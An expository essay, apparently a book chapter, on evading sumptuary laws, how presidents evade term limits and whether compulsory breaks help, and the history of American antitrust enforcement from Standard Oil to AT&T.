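The simplest way to evade a dress law was to wear something it didn't ban. A law had to name the fabrics, furs or ornaments it prohibited, and tailors could always invent new ones. In a comic tale by the fourteenth-century Florentine writer Franco Sacchetti, an official stops a woman for wearing too many buttons, and she replies that they are not buttons because there are no buttonholes. Critics of the laws in eighteenth-century France also argued that people just replaced one luxury with another.

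Rich people could also pay to wear forbidden clothes. Some Italian cities let an owner register a forbidden garment for a fee, and officials then marked it as lawful. Fines could have the same effect. In Venice a heavy fine was 25 ducats, eight times the monthly fee of the notary who handled the cases. If officials caught one offence in ten, the average fine per offence would be 2.5 ducats. A great merchant's family could treat that as a surcharge, but a craftsman's family would have to obey. Desierto and Koyama note that fines sometimes worked much like a tax on luxury, and that cities could come to depend on the income. A city that depended on this income would have little reason to want everyone to obey.

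### Whom the laws protected

One purpose of sumptuary laws was to save the rich from "fruitless competition" with one another, according to a 1963 book by the historian Michael Postan and others, quoted in *Living Nobly*, an essay on the website of the clothing shop No Man Walks Alone. If two families each spend 60 florins on clothes only because the other does, a law limiting both to 20 would save each family 40 florins without changing their relative rank.

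A fifteenth-century preacher claimed that Florentine women paid from six to more than sixty florins for a pair of shoes, when a skilled worker earned about 37 florins a year. He may have exaggerated, since a modern estimate is that very few women spent so much, but some families did have 40 per cent of their wealth in clothes.

Desierto and Koyama use a model to support their rival explanation, that the laws protected the rank of those already on top. The elite in the model cares about "status distance", the gap between its own spending on luxuries and everyone else's. It can widen the gap by buying more luxuries or by passing a law restricting other people's. A law costs money to enforce, and the cost rises as more people break it.

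Sumptuary laws were most common at middling incomes, perhaps because poorer people can't buy luxuries and richer ones can afford to break the law, which makes enforcement so expensive that the elite gives up. Desierto and Koyama write the probability of a law as *v* + (1 − *v*)*w*, where *v* is the chance that the elite would gain even from a law that people disobeyed, and *w* is the chance that people would obey. If *v* is 0.1 and *w* is 0.7, the probability is 0.73. If wealth makes people less willing to obey and *w* falls to 0.2, the probability falls to 0.28.

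The test of the model draws on 1,181 sumptuary laws from across Europe between 1100 and 1850. The link between these laws and middling incomes rests on only 50 observations and becomes less precise after accounting for lasting differences between countries. The evidence from plague in more than 40 Italian cities is stronger. Each outbreak led to about a fifth more sumptuary laws over the following two decades.

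The effect of plague was also clear in cities with a history of self-government through communes, and absent in cities without one. Desierto and Koyama's explanation is that a despot could take enough from his subjects to outspend them easily, whereas the rulers of a republic took less and felt the competition more. However, the difference is much smaller when they divide the cities into republics and non-republics. They add that a family as rich as the Medici would have had less need of sumptuary laws, because nobody could match its spending.

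Rivalry within the elite could also explain the Italian results. The leading families of a republic were near equals and had reason to fear that one of them would rise above the rest, while a despot's courtiers already ranked below him. The model can't distinguish this explanation from Desierto and Koyama's, because it treats the elite as a single actor that limits only the people below it.

The text of a law is a better guide to its purpose. A law meant to stop the rich from ruining themselves should bind the richest as tightly as anyone, as the Roman banquet laws did. Codes that allowed more luxury at each higher rank mainly protected nobles from rich commoners. The English repeal of 1604 fits neither explanation very well, since it arose at least partly from a quarrel over whether the king should be able to regulate dress by proclamation.

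### Holdings and display compared

India's land ceilings were still in force after half a century, and European governments passed sumptuary laws for more than 600 years. The number of sumptuary laws overstates their success, though, because Desierto and Koyama's count includes renewals, and repeated renewals may mean that people were ignoring the laws. By the eighteenth century, even an English servant could save up for an eight-shilling ready-made gown, and officials in France struggled to tell who was entitled to wear what.

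Land ceilings and sumptuary laws both changed behaviour, though often only in form, as landowners changed the names on the register and the rich changed the cut of their clothes. Obeying a land ceiling left a landowner with less land, less rent and fewer dependants, whereas obeying a sumptuary law left a merchant with more money to spend on loans, bribes or soldiers. A sumptuary law could therefore fail to limit power even if it was perfectly enforced. Its only direct connection with power was a rule in some Italian cities that often kept men with unpaid fines out of public office, but those rich enough to pose a political threat could pay their fines.

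Land ceilings did more harm than sumptuary laws because they threatened important interests. In Rome the attempt to enforce one ended in a murder, and in India the ceilings may have reduced harvests. Sumptuary laws cost less money but exposed ordinary people, especially women, to searches and informers. In 1433 Florence strengthened its sumptuary committee by requiring that at least five members come from the major guilds. The committee could fine the Medici family for its clothes but had no authority over the family's bank, and the next year Cosimo de' Medici returned from exile and took control of the city.

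## Presidential term limits and how presidents evade them

By 2019, 84 per cent of presidential and semi-presidential systems limited how long a president could serve, according to *Constitutional End Games* (Dixon and Landau, 2020). (In a semi-presidential system, the president shares the government with a prime minister who answers to parliament.) The usual rule, in force in 57 per cent of these countries, allows two terms and then bars the president for life. Between 2000 and 2018, presidents or their allies tried to evade a term limit in about a quarter of the cases where one was due to take effect, and they usually succeeded.

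### From Washington's retirement to the Twenty-Second Amendment

The US Constitution of 1787 set no limit on how many times a president could be re-elected. Thomas Jefferson considered this one of its worst defects. In a letter to James Madison that December, he predicted that voters would always re-elect a sitting president, who would in practice serve for life.

Alexander Hamilton defended the Constitution's lack of presidential term limits in *Federalist* 72 (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays urging New York to ratify it. He argued that a president who cannot be re-elected has less reason to behave well and more reason to enrich himself while in office. He also thought term limits would deprive the country of an experienced leader, perhaps in the middle of a war, and cause policy to change with each new president. An ambitious president who could never return to office would be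 more tempted to seize power than one who hoped to win another term. Hamilton thought a temporary ban on re-election would do nearly as much harm as a permanent one.

George Washington declined a third term in 1796, and later presidents followed his example for nearly 150 years, as James Osborne (2026) recounts in *Can a US president run for a third term?* Washington mainly wanted to retire, but Jefferson turned the example into a principle when he refused a third term in 1807. Parties and voters helped enforce it. Republicans denied Ulysses Grant the nomination for a third term in 1880, and voters rejected Theodore Roosevelt when he ran for one in 1912.

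Franklin Roosevelt broke the custom in 1940 and won a fourth election in 1944. In 1947, two years after his death, Congress proposed the Twenty-Second Amendment, which bars anyone from being elected president more than twice. Republicans had just won control of Congress after losing to Roosevelt four times, and every Republican who voted on the amendment supported it. The states ratified it in 1951, and Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican, was the first president it bound.

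Latin American republics wrote limits into their constitutions much earlier. Argentina's constitution of 1853 contained one of the first bans on consecutive terms. In Mexico, Porfirio Díaz rebelled in 1876 under the slogan of no re-election and then held power for most of the next 35 years. The revolution that drove him out revived the slogan, and no one may now serve more than one six-year term as president. The ban has held, but for some seventy years every president came from a single ruling party, the PRI. Party members stayed loyal partly because the rule kept opening offices they could hope to fill.

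Many more countries adopted limits after 1990. In Africa, 32 of 38 constitutions adopted them between 1990 and 2005, according to research by Daniel Posner and Daniel Young that Dixon and Landau cite. Coups, assassinations and other forced exits accounted for at least 70 per cent of African leaders' departures in the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, but only 19 per cent between 2000 and 2005. Term limits don't explain the whole decline, because competitive elections spread at the same time, but nine of the seventeen leaders who left voluntarily between 2000 and 2005 did so when they reached their limit.

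### Incumbents, voters and experience

Supporters of limits argue that a sitting president is very hard to beat. In Latin America between 1998 and 2006, presidents who ran for a second consecutive term won 90 per cent of the time. This doesn't prove they had an unfair advantage, since voters may simply have liked them, so it is more useful to compare incumbents with new candidates from the same party. In African elections, incumbents won 93 per cent of the time and new candidates from their parties won 52 per cent. In the more democratic countries, the figures were 64 and 50 per cent.

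Leaving out the authoritarian governments shrinks the gap from 41 points to 14, which suggests that much of the incumbent's advantage in Africa comes from control of the police, state media and public money. Only 16 of the 26 US presidents who sought a second consecutive term in a general election won it. Term limits therefore matter most where a president can misuse the state to win elections, which is also where he can most easily remove them.

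A president who stays for three or four terms can also fill the courts and the electoral commission with people who owe him their jobs. A term limit can even help an authoritarian government survive, because rivals who know the leader must leave have a reason to wait instead of plotting a coup.

Critics still rely largely on Hamilton's objections and add that a limit stops voters from choosing the person they want. Supporters reply that voters want the limit. Afrobarometer, a polling organisation, found that 75 per cent of people in 34 African countries favoured a two-term maximum. But a majority can approve of the rule and still want an exception for a president it likes, just as Roman voters exempted Scipio Aemilianus from a rule they otherwise kept. Álvaro Uribe, president of Colombia from 2002 to 2010, reportedly had an approval rating as high as 90 per cent while he was seeking a third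 term.

### How often presidents try to stay

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg et al., 2020) provides the most thorough count. It identifies 234 occasions in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018 when a president's last permitted term expired, and uses news reports and scholarship to find what happened each time. A president who faced two limits counts twice. Colombia's Álvaro Uribe, for example, appears for 2006, when he had the constitution changed to allow a second term, and again for 2010, when he failed to get a third.

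They counted any formal step, such as a bill or a court case, as an attempt to evade term limits. For vaguer proposals, they considered whether the president had taken concrete steps and whether the idea had caused unrest. They counted Zambia's Frederick Chiluba, although he dropped his amendment the day before parliament was due to receive it. They did not count Donald Trump, who joked in 2018, when China was about to abolish its limit, that Americans might "give that a shot someday".

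*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* reports 60 attempts in 234 cases (26 per cent), of which 40 succeeded (17 per cent of all cases, or about one in six). Its abstract gives a higher figure, saying that a third of presidents who reached their limit tried to stay, which would mean that about two in nine overstayed. In six of the 60 attempts, the intended beneficiary was a former or future president rather than the incumbent. An older count by Tom Ginsburg, James Melton and Zachary Elkins, which goes back to the eighteenth century, also found attempts in about a quarter of cases (89 of 352), but 71 of those succeeded. Outside the most secure democracies, about half of presidents tried to stay.

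The motives of presidents who left on time are harder to determine. Some wanted to retire, some respected the custom of leaving, and others expected any attempt to stay to fail. Versteeg and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how many left because of the limit itself.

None of the 60 attempts involved simply ignoring the constitution, and in 46 of them the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. A two-term limit is hard to break discreetly because anyone can count a leader's terms. China's government routinely violates the free-speech clause of its constitution without amending it, but when Xi Jinping wanted to stay beyond ten years, the legislature amended the constitution, with 2,958 of 2,964 members in favour.

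### Five ways to stay in power

The table classifies each attempt by the main strategy the president used.

| Strategy | Attempts | Successes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 | Rwanda, 2015 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 | Bolivia, 2009 |
| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 | Nicaragua, 2009 |
| Install a controlled successor | 6 | 2 | Russia, 2008 |
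| Delay the election | 3 | 3 | Angola, 2002 to 2012 |

Presidents often evade term limits by amending the constitution, because this makes staying in office legal. In Rwanda, about 3.6 million of some six million voters signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again. The change needed approval from three quarters of each chamber and then from voters in a referendum, where about 98 per cent voted in favour. The new text limits future presidents to two five-year terms, but it allowed Kagame to serve an extra seven-year term first and then two of the new ones, so he could stay until 2034.

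All sixteen amendments to abolish the term limit passed, but only four of the fifteen that would have added one term did. Versteeg and colleagues think abolition succeeded more often because only very strong presidents attempt it. The perfect record also depends on how they classified the attempts, since it leaves out a failed one in Malawi. President Bakili Muluzi tried to abolish the limit in 2002 and fell three votes short of the two-thirds majority he needed. He then proposed a single extra term, which never reached a final vote.

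A new constitution lets a president argue that his earlier terms don't count toward its term limit. Bolivians elected Evo Morales in 2005, and a constitution adopted in 2009 allowed two consecutive terms. In 2013 the constitutional court ruled that his first term didn't count toward the new limit, and he won again in 2014. All five presidents who used this strategy were allowed to run, and four stayed in office. The exception was Abdoulaye Wade of Senegal, who won his case in court in 2012 but lost the election, partly because voters resented the manoeuvre. Few presidents would write a new constitution just for this purpose, because an assembly that can change everything is hard to control. When Robert Mugabe called for a new constitution in Zimbabwe, he ended up with the country's first presidential term limit.

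Courts can also remove a limit. Nicaragua's constitution barred Daniel Ortega from running in 2011. He argued before the supreme court that the limit violated his right to equality because legislators faced no such limit. The court agreed and added that barring him would amount to his "political death". Courts in Honduras and Bolivia later used similar arguments from international human rights law. The Bolivian court ruled in 2017, the year after voters narrowly refused in a referendum to let Morales run again. With this strategy, a president has to persuade only a majority of a small group of judges instead of legislators or voters.

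A president can evade a term limit by governing through a successor he controls, much as the Medici governed Florence through other men who held office. Vladimir Putin reached his limit of two consecutive terms in 2008, backed Dmitry Medvedev for the presidency and became prime minister. Observers thought Putin remained the more powerful of the two, and he returned as president in 2012. The other recorded success, in Azerbaijan, is doubtful because Heydar Aliyev was already gravely ill when his son took over in October 2003, and he died that December.

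Choosing a loyal successor usually fails because the new president gains powers of his own and may stop taking orders, and because the choice offends the politicians who were passed over. In 2002 Kenya's Daniel arap Moi picked the inexperienced Uhuru Kenyatta, who he thought could "be guided". Senior members of Moi's party joined the opposition, which won the election. In Guatemala, Sandra Torres divorced President Álvaro Colom in 2011 to avoid a ban on candidates related to the president, but the supreme court still kept her off the ballot.

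Delaying an election requires a crisis serious enough to make the delay believable. Angola's civil war ended in 2002, the year José Eduardo dos Santos was due to leave. His government kept saying the country wasn't ready to vote, and held no presidential election until 2012. By then a new constitution had restarted the count of his terms.

The success rates come from very few cases. A strategy that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding three times out of three. The rates are also a poor guide to which method would work for a given president, because presidents choose the method that suits their circumstances, such as going to court when they control the judges or seeking an amendment when they control the legislature.

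### Courts and popular resistance

Courts helped in about 30 per cent of the successful evasions, either by removing a limit or by approving some other manoeuvre, mainly because presidents often influence who sits on the court. In Bolivia voters elect the constitutional judges, but only from candidates approved by two thirds of the legislature, which Morales's party dominated. Threats can also sway judges. In 2015 Burundi's constitutional court ruled that Pierre Nkurunziza's first term did not count towards the limit because parliament, rather than voters, had chosen him. The court's vice-president fled to Rwanda and said that colleagues had changed their votes after death threats.

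Even a court willing to rule against a president needs other people to enforce its decisions. In 2009 Niger's constitutional court rejected Mamadou Tandja's plan for a referendum to keep him in office. He replaced the judges, ruled by decree and held the referendum anyway. The army overthrew him six months later.

Courts have blocked attempts to evade presidential term limits in at least four countries. In 2010 Colombia's constitutional court struck down the referendum that would have let Uribe seek a third term. It found by seven votes to two that the procedure was defective and by five to four that the change would effectively replace the constitution. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office. Versteeg and colleagues call this court the only one that ever halted an evasion, but their own study includes two others. The Guatemalan supreme court stopped Torres, and in 2018 the Caribbean Court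 of Justice, Guyana's final court of appeal, refused to let a former Guyanese president run again. Dixon and Landau add that in 2009 Malawi's supreme court blocked Muluzi's attempt to return after a term out of office. In these last three cases the court ruled against someone who was not the sitting president, which may have made the ruling easier.

Popular resistance has a better record against amendments. It stopped twelve of the fifteen that failed, while the president's own party stopped two and the Colombian court stopped one. In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré had ruled for 27 years when he sought another amendment in 2014. Former allies had already founded an opposition party, tens of thousands of people protested, and some burned down the parliament building. The army then forced him to resign. In Paraguay in 2017, protesters set fire to the Congress building after senators approved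 an amendment that would have let President Horacio Cartes seek a second term. The Catholic Church joined the opposition, and Cartes announced in a letter to the archbishop that he would not run.

Protest is easier to organise against a third term than against most abuses of power. People who agree on little else can agree that the president's two terms are over, and an amendment gives them a date and a place to gather. In an authoritarian country, people who dislike the president often hide it, so neither he nor they know how many opponents he has. A small protest can reveal the true number and grow quickly. This also helps explain why so many presidents start amendments they can't finish.

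The study does not establish that protest usually works, because it shows that most failed amendments met resistance but not how many successful ones did. In Cameroon, dozens of people died in 2008 during protests partly against the abolition of term limits, and Paul Biya stayed in power. Some opponents of Nkurunziza's third term also died in protests, and he stayed too. The study's definition of an attempt may also exaggerate the role of protest, because a vague proposal that a president quietly dropped was less likely to count if nobody had protested against it. Versteeg and colleagues say such borderline cases were few.

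### Cases since 2018

Xi Jinping began his third term in March 2023. In Russia, a 2020 amendment excluded Putin's earlier terms from the limit and allowed him to stay in office until 2036. In Bolivia, Morales ran in 2019 after the court had allowed him to stand again. The opposition accused him of fraud, and he resigned after weeks of protest and a call from the army commander to step down. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights stated in an advisory opinion that indefinite re-election is not a human right. This undercut the main argument that the courts in Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia had used.

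In 2024, Senegal's constitutional council stopped a sitting president from prolonging his term. That February, Macky Sall postponed the election to replace him three weeks before it was due, and parliament moved it to December. The council ruled this illegal, the election went ahead in March, and Sall left office on time. Public pressure helped the judges. People were already protesting in the streets, and an earlier wave of deadly unrest had preceded Sall's promise not to seek a third term.

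El Salvador shows how a president can combine several methods. In 2021 the legislature replaced the judges of the constitutional chamber, and the new judges ruled that Nayib Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had long been understood to forbid. He won easily in 2024. Until January 2025, a constitutional amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures, with an election in between. Legislators then changed that rule so that three quarters of a single legislature could amend the constitution. On 31 July 2025 they used the new procedure to allow indefinite re-election and lengthen the president's term from five years to six, by a vote of 57 to 3.

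The rules for electing the legislature also helped Bukele. In 2023 the legislature cut its size from 84 seats to 60 and adopted a counting method that favours large parties. His party then won 54 seats with about 71 per cent of the vote. Under strict proportionality it would have won about 42, slightly short of the 45 needed for an amendment, although small allied parties might have supplied the rest. A supermajority requirement is meant to make the government get its opponents' consent, but it doesn't do this if the government can win enough seats by itself.

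Under Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution, an amendment that extended the time a person could hold an office could not benefit anyone who had already held that office. President Emmerson Mnangagwa's second and last term was due to end in 2028, and his supporters had campaigned for him to stay until 2030. In July 2026 a new law lengthened terms and ended the popular vote for president. Longer terms let a president stay in office without changing the number of terms he may serve. Ending the popular vote may matter more in the long run, because voters can no longer defeat a president at the polls, as Senegal's voters defeated Wade after the courts had let him run.

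In the United States, Rediff's *I'd love to run for 3rd term but* (2026) reported that Trump acknowledged in August 2026 that the Twenty-Second Amendment bars him from a third term, although he would love to run. Free Press Journal's *'I'd Love To Run Again If I Had Chance'* reported that he said much the same on a podcast and pointed to his strong polling numbers. El Imparcial's *Trump descarta competir por un tercer mandato en 2028* (2026) noted that he had announced neither a candidacy nor a legal strategy for staying beyond January 2029. But Roll Call's *Trump keeps 2028 door cracked* (2026) showed him in a "Trump 2028" hat at a dinner that July, and quoted a professor who said that Roosevelt's hedging had kept other Democrats "frozen" in the 1940 campaign. Such hints can benefit a president even if he never runs, because they discourage rivals in his party from starting their own campaigns.

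Repealing the amendment would require two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Its wording may leave a gap, because it forbids anyone to be elected president more than twice but does not expressly forbid a twice-elected president to serve again. The law professor Akhil Reed Amar suggested in 2008 that two politicians might hold power for up to sixteen years by alternating as president and vice-president, with one resigning so the other could take over. The Twelfth Amendment bars anyone ineligible to be president from becoming vice-president, but lawyers disagree about whether that covers someone ineligible only to be elected, and no court has decided the question.

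### Permanent bans and compulsory breaks

Dixon and Landau argue that the American rule is a poor model for fragile democracies. A president who can never return has little to lose by trying to stay. They call this the "end game" problem, and it is close to what Hamilton feared. They propose a compulsory break, in which a president must leave after one or two terms but may run again later. About 15 per cent of presidential and semi-presidential systems had such a rule in 2019. In Chile, Michelle Bachelet served from 2006 to 2010, sat out a term and served again from 2014 to 2018.

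Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Suppose another term is worth 100 to a president, and a failed attempt to stay is worth −50 because of disgrace and legal trouble. If an attempt has a two-thirds chance of success, roughly the rate since 2000, trying is worth 50 (⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 50). Under a permanent ban, he will try to stay if a quiet retirement is worth only 20. If the law instead requires only a break between terms, he can also hope to return. With an even chance of a later term that he values at 80, leaving is worth 60 (20 + ½ × 80), so he leaves.

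The result depends on the president's age and strength. An old president who values a later term at only 30 would get 35 by leaving, so he would try to stay. A president who is sure to succeed would also try, because trying is then worth 100. A compulsory break can therefore influence a president whose chances are uncertain, but it does little to deter one who already controls the legislature and the courts.

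The evidence for the proposal is suggestive at best. In eleven Latin American countries with compulsory breaks, former presidents ran in half of the elections in which they were eligible. This shows that many wanted to return, but not that the hope of returning persuaded them to leave. Putin complied with a compulsory break in 2008 and kept most of his power. Dixon and Landau recognise this danger and propose limits on rule through relatives and close associates, along with respected non-partisan posts for former presidents. Similarly, a foundation set up by the businessman Mo Ibrahim offers a cash prize to African leaders who governed well and left when their terms ended.

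Ortega's case supports the argument about the end game, although Nicaragua's rule also required a break between terms. The rule allowed only two terms in a lifetime, and he had already served one in the 1980s, so by 2009 the limit was permanent for him. Mexico's ban is as strict as possible, but presidents have obeyed it. The ruling party had its own reasons to enforce it, and Dixon and Landau accept that a strong party can do what constitutional design cannot.

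Ecuador shows the risk a president takes by accepting a compulsory break from office. In 2015 the legislature abolished the limit on re-election, but the change took effect only after the 2017 election, so Rafael Correa could not run that year. His chosen successor, Lenín Moreno, soon turned against him, and in 2018 Moreno held a referendum that restored the two-term limit and barred Correa from returning to the presidency. A president who remembers this will put less trust in a promise that he can come back.

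Another approach is to make the limit harder to change. In 2002 Muluzi fell three votes short of the two-thirds majority he needed in Malawi's parliament, which gave the opposition time to grow. But a president who can't meet a high threshold may find another way to change the constitution. Correa lacked the votes for an ordinary amendment when he took office in 2007, so he called a referendum on a constituent assembly, which wrote a new constitution. Honduras made its single-term limit unamendable and threatened anyone who proposed changing it with the loss of public office. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya on suspicion that he was planning to propose a change. Six years later the supreme court struck down the limit, and President Juan Orlando Hernández won a second term in 2017. A threshold works best when judges independent of the president can prevent him from bypassing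 it.

### Whether limits improve government

Most of the countries without a presidential limit in 2019 were authoritarian, including Belarus, Azerbaijan and Cameroon. Dixon and Landau take this as evidence that the absence of limits erodes democracy. The causation also runs the other way, because in all three countries an entrenched president had removed an earlier limit. Comparisons between countries therefore can't show how much a limit protects democracy.

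US states allow a better comparison, because some governors can run again and others can't. Timothy Besley and Anne Case studied governors from 1950 to 1986 and found that taxes and spending changed when Democratic governors reached their last permitted term. James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011) later separated two of Hamilton's objections. They found that among governors with the same experience, economic growth was higher and taxes were lower under those who could run again. They also found that re-elected governors did better than first-term governors, but this reflects selection as well as experience, because voters tend to remove weak governors after one term.

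These findings suggest that term limits do some harm in ordinary government. They provide little evidence on the main benefit supporters claim, preventing one person from taking over the state. Few American governors could do that even without a limit, since federal courts and a national government stand above them. A country might reasonably accept somewhat worse policy in a president's last term in exchange for a lower risk of dictatorship, but nobody has measured both effects in the same place.

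The case for limiting legislators is weaker. Twenty-one states adopted such limits in the 1990s, although courts and legislatures later removed some of them. In 2002 John Carey and colleagues surveyed legislators in all fifty states and found that the limits had almost no effect on what kinds of people won seats, although supporters had promised more ordinary citizens. Legislators in states with limits paid less attention to their districts. They also reported that governors and the state bureaucracy had gained influence, while party leaders and committee chairs had lost it. These are legislators' own impressions, but they are easy to explain, since a committee chair with four years' experience knows less about the budget than the officials who prepare it every year.

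The overall effect on lobbyists is less clear than the gain for governors. Critics often predict that lobbyists will gain for the same reason, since new legislators need information and lobbyists readily supply it. But each time a group of members leaves, lobbyists also lose friendships they spent years building.

The evidence on competition is mixed too. Kermit Daniel and John Lott found that California's term limits led to closer races and fewer unopposed candidates, but much of the research that Butcher reviews found that few challengers ran until a seat was vacant. Dixon and Landau leave legislators out of their proposal for similar reasons. In fragile democracies, the president is often strong because the legislature is weak, and an inexperienced legislature is less able to refuse a president who asks for another term.

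## Antitrust: breaking up private power

Unlike a president, whose term runs out, the majority owner of a company can run it for life and then leave it to his children. The main American check on such owners has been antitrust, the law against monopoly and agreements or mergers that restrict competition. Congress passed the first federal antitrust law, the Sherman Act, in 1890.

Senator John Sherman of Ohio worried about trusts, in which the owners of competing companies handed their shares to a few trustees who ran the companies as one business. In a speech of 21 March 1890, printed in the Congressional Record, Sherman said that a trust often put a whole industry under a single man. He called this "a kingly prerogative, inconsistent with our form of government", and argued that people who would not submit to an emperor should not submit to an "autocrat of trade".

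Sherman also complained about prices. His draft bill covered any arrangement that tended "to advance the cost to the consumer". He praised large corporations for making goods and transport cheaper, provided others could compete on the same terms. He didn't have to choose between lowering prices and limiting private power, because he believed the trusts were both raising prices and concentrating power. Lawyers have argued ever since about companies that do only one of the two.

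### Power or prices

Louis Brandeis, a Boston lawyer who advised Woodrow Wilson and later sat on the Supreme Court, was most concerned with private power. In *Other People's Money* (1914) he attacked the bankers around J. P. Morgan, who used the public's savings to control railways and manufacturers. A congressional committee had found that Morgan's partners and the directors of a few allied banks held 341 directorships in 112 corporations. Brandeis thought such men endangered democracy even if they ran their companies well. He also doubted that they ran them well, because he thought nobody could understand so many businesses at once.

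Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, rejected this view in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). He argued that Congress in 1890 had wanted only to protect consumers, and that judges who shielded small firms from efficient rivals did so at consumers' expense. A year later the Supreme Court borrowed his description of the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription". Bork used "consumer welfare" in an unusual sense, counting the gains of a company's owners as well as those of its customers.

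Suppose a merger saves the companies $10 million a year but lets them raise prices. Customers pay $6 million more, and those who stop buying lose another $1 million in value. The owners are $16 million better off and the customers $7 million worse off, for a net gain of $9 million. Bork's test would allow the merger, while a test that counted only customers would block it. Brandeis would have asked how powerful the owners already were, which these figures don't measure.

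Bork's history is one-sided, as Sherman's remarks about kings and emperors show, but his practical argument is better. A court can estimate a price rise, but it has no agreed way to measure how much private power is too much, and a judge who tries may punish whoever he dislikes, as Athenian voters could. Bork's approach is weak when a company charges low prices, or nothing, while its owner gains influence over news, elections or other people's businesses.

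Lina Khan made a version of this objection in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox* (2017), an article she wrote as a law student. She argued that Amazon had kept prices low while making its competitors depend on its website and warehouses. From 2021 to 2025 she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares federal antitrust enforcement with the Department of Justice. She and her allies revived Brandeis's aim among enforcers, but they had to argue before judges who wanted proof of harm to competition.

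### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as rivals fixing a price. Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or trying to. The Clayton Act of 1914 added a ban on mergers that may substantially lessen competition.

None of these laws makes size itself illegal. Senator George Hoar, who helped write the final text of the Sherman Act, assured his colleagues that a man who won all the business because nobody else could do it as well was not a monopolist. Courts have kept to this view, holding that a company violates section 2 only if it has monopoly power and gained or kept it by improper means, rather than through a better product, skill or luck. Unlike a land ceiling, antitrust therefore limits conduct more than holdings.

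Congress has occasionally gone further. In 1935 it ordered electricity and gas holding companies to sell off scattered subsidiaries until each ran roughly one connected system, without requiring proof that any company had misbehaved. That law lasted seventy years. In the 1970s Senator Philip Hart proposed a similar approach for all industries. His bill, which Congress never passed, would have let courts presume monopoly power where four or fewer companies made half the sales.

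When a company breaks antitrust law, a judge can impose a structural remedy, a conduct remedy or both. A structural remedy, such as a break-up or a forced sale, is hard to carry out but needs little supervision once complete. A conduct remedy keeps the company whole but sets rules for its behaviour, such as dealing with rivals on equal terms. It is easier to begin, but someone has to monitor the company because it still has an incentive to favour itself. The Department of Justice warned in its case over Google's advertising business that conduct orders alone would turn the court and the government into "ad tech bureaucrats".

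### Measuring concentration

To judge a merger before it happens, American agencies use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in a market. If four companies have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the index is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

Squaring gives large companies more weight. A monopolist scores 10,000, while a hundred equal companies score 100. If the two smallest companies merge, their combined share is 30 per cent, and the index becomes 1,600 + 900 + 900 = 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging companies' shares, here 2 × 20 × 10 = 400.

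The two agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. They set these thresholds in guidelines published in 2023, which the Trump administration kept in 2025. The merger in the example far exceeds both, and it would also have exceeded the looser 2010 thresholds of 200 points and 2,500. The companies can still try to show that new competitors would enter the market, or that the figures are misleading for some other reason.

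The index depends on how one defines the market. A company with 80 per cent of a market contributes 6,400 points, but if a judge decides that the market is four times as large, the company's share falls to 20 per cent and its contribution to 400. The index also does not account for who owns the companies. If one investor held a controlling stake in all four, the index would still be 3,000.

### Standard Oil

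A single state could not limit business owners who were able to reorganise in another. John D. Rockefeller and his partners controlled about 90 per cent of American oil refining by around 1880, and in 1882 they put their companies into a trust. Ohio's supreme court ordered their Ohio company to leave the trust in 1892. The same men kept running the businesses together, and in 1899 they moved control to a holding company in New Jersey, which had changed its law to let one corporation own shares in others.

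The federal government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the break-up order of 1911 made the holding company give its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders. Rockefeller, who owned about a quarter of the parent, now owned about a quarter of each part. On paper, the break-up greatly reduced market concentration. Standard's share of refining had already fallen to about 64 per cent, which contributed 4,096 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Split equally among 34 companies, the same share would contribute only about 120.

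The new companies mostly kept to their old territories. In 1917 the FTC reported that they were hardly competing with one another on gasoline, and blamed the shareholders they had in common. Competition grew as the owners sold shares and the companies expanded into each other's regions. The break-up may also have helped innovation. Engineers at the Indiana company had asked the New York head office to fund a new kind of still that got more gasoline out of each barrel, but the directors refused. After 1911 the Indiana board could approve it on its own.

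The break-up helped make Rockefeller richer. His biographer Ron Chernow puts his fortune at about $300 million in 1911 and $900 million in 1913. Americans were buying cars, which raised demand for gasoline. The separate companies also had to publish their accounts, and investors found that the old parent company had been worth more than they thought.

His family kept a good deal of power over the companies as well. In 1929, eighteen years after the break-up, John D. Rockefeller Jr. decided that the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana had behaved dishonestly in a national bribery scandal. The family then held only about 15 per cent of the shares, but he persuaded enough other shareholders to vote the chairman out.

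### AT&T and Microsoft

The telephone monopoly AT&T had about three million shareholders and, unlike Rockefeller's Standard Oil, no controlling owner. The Department of Justice sued in 1974, accusing AT&T of using its local networks to keep rivals out of the long-distance and equipment markets. Under a settlement that took effect on 1 January 1984, AT&T kept its long-distance business and its factories, and gave up its local networks to seven regional companies.

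AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 per cent in 1984 to less than 45 per cent in 1997, which cut its contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration from 8,100 points to about 2,000. Prices also fell, although some of the drop came from regulators lowering the fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones. The break-up worked well because AT&T no longer owned the local companies, so they had no reason to favour it over its rivals.

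Local service was still a monopoly in most places, and the regional companies began to merge soon after Congress loosened the rules in 1996. One of them, SBC, bought two others, then bought AT&T itself in 2005 and took its name. It bought another regional company in 2006, which gave it four of the original seven. Two more had become part of Verizon, so three companies ended up with all seven networks. The old monopoly did not return, because mobile phones and cable had arrived by then. But a court order that splits a company does not prevent its parts from merging decades later unless someone keeps blocking them.

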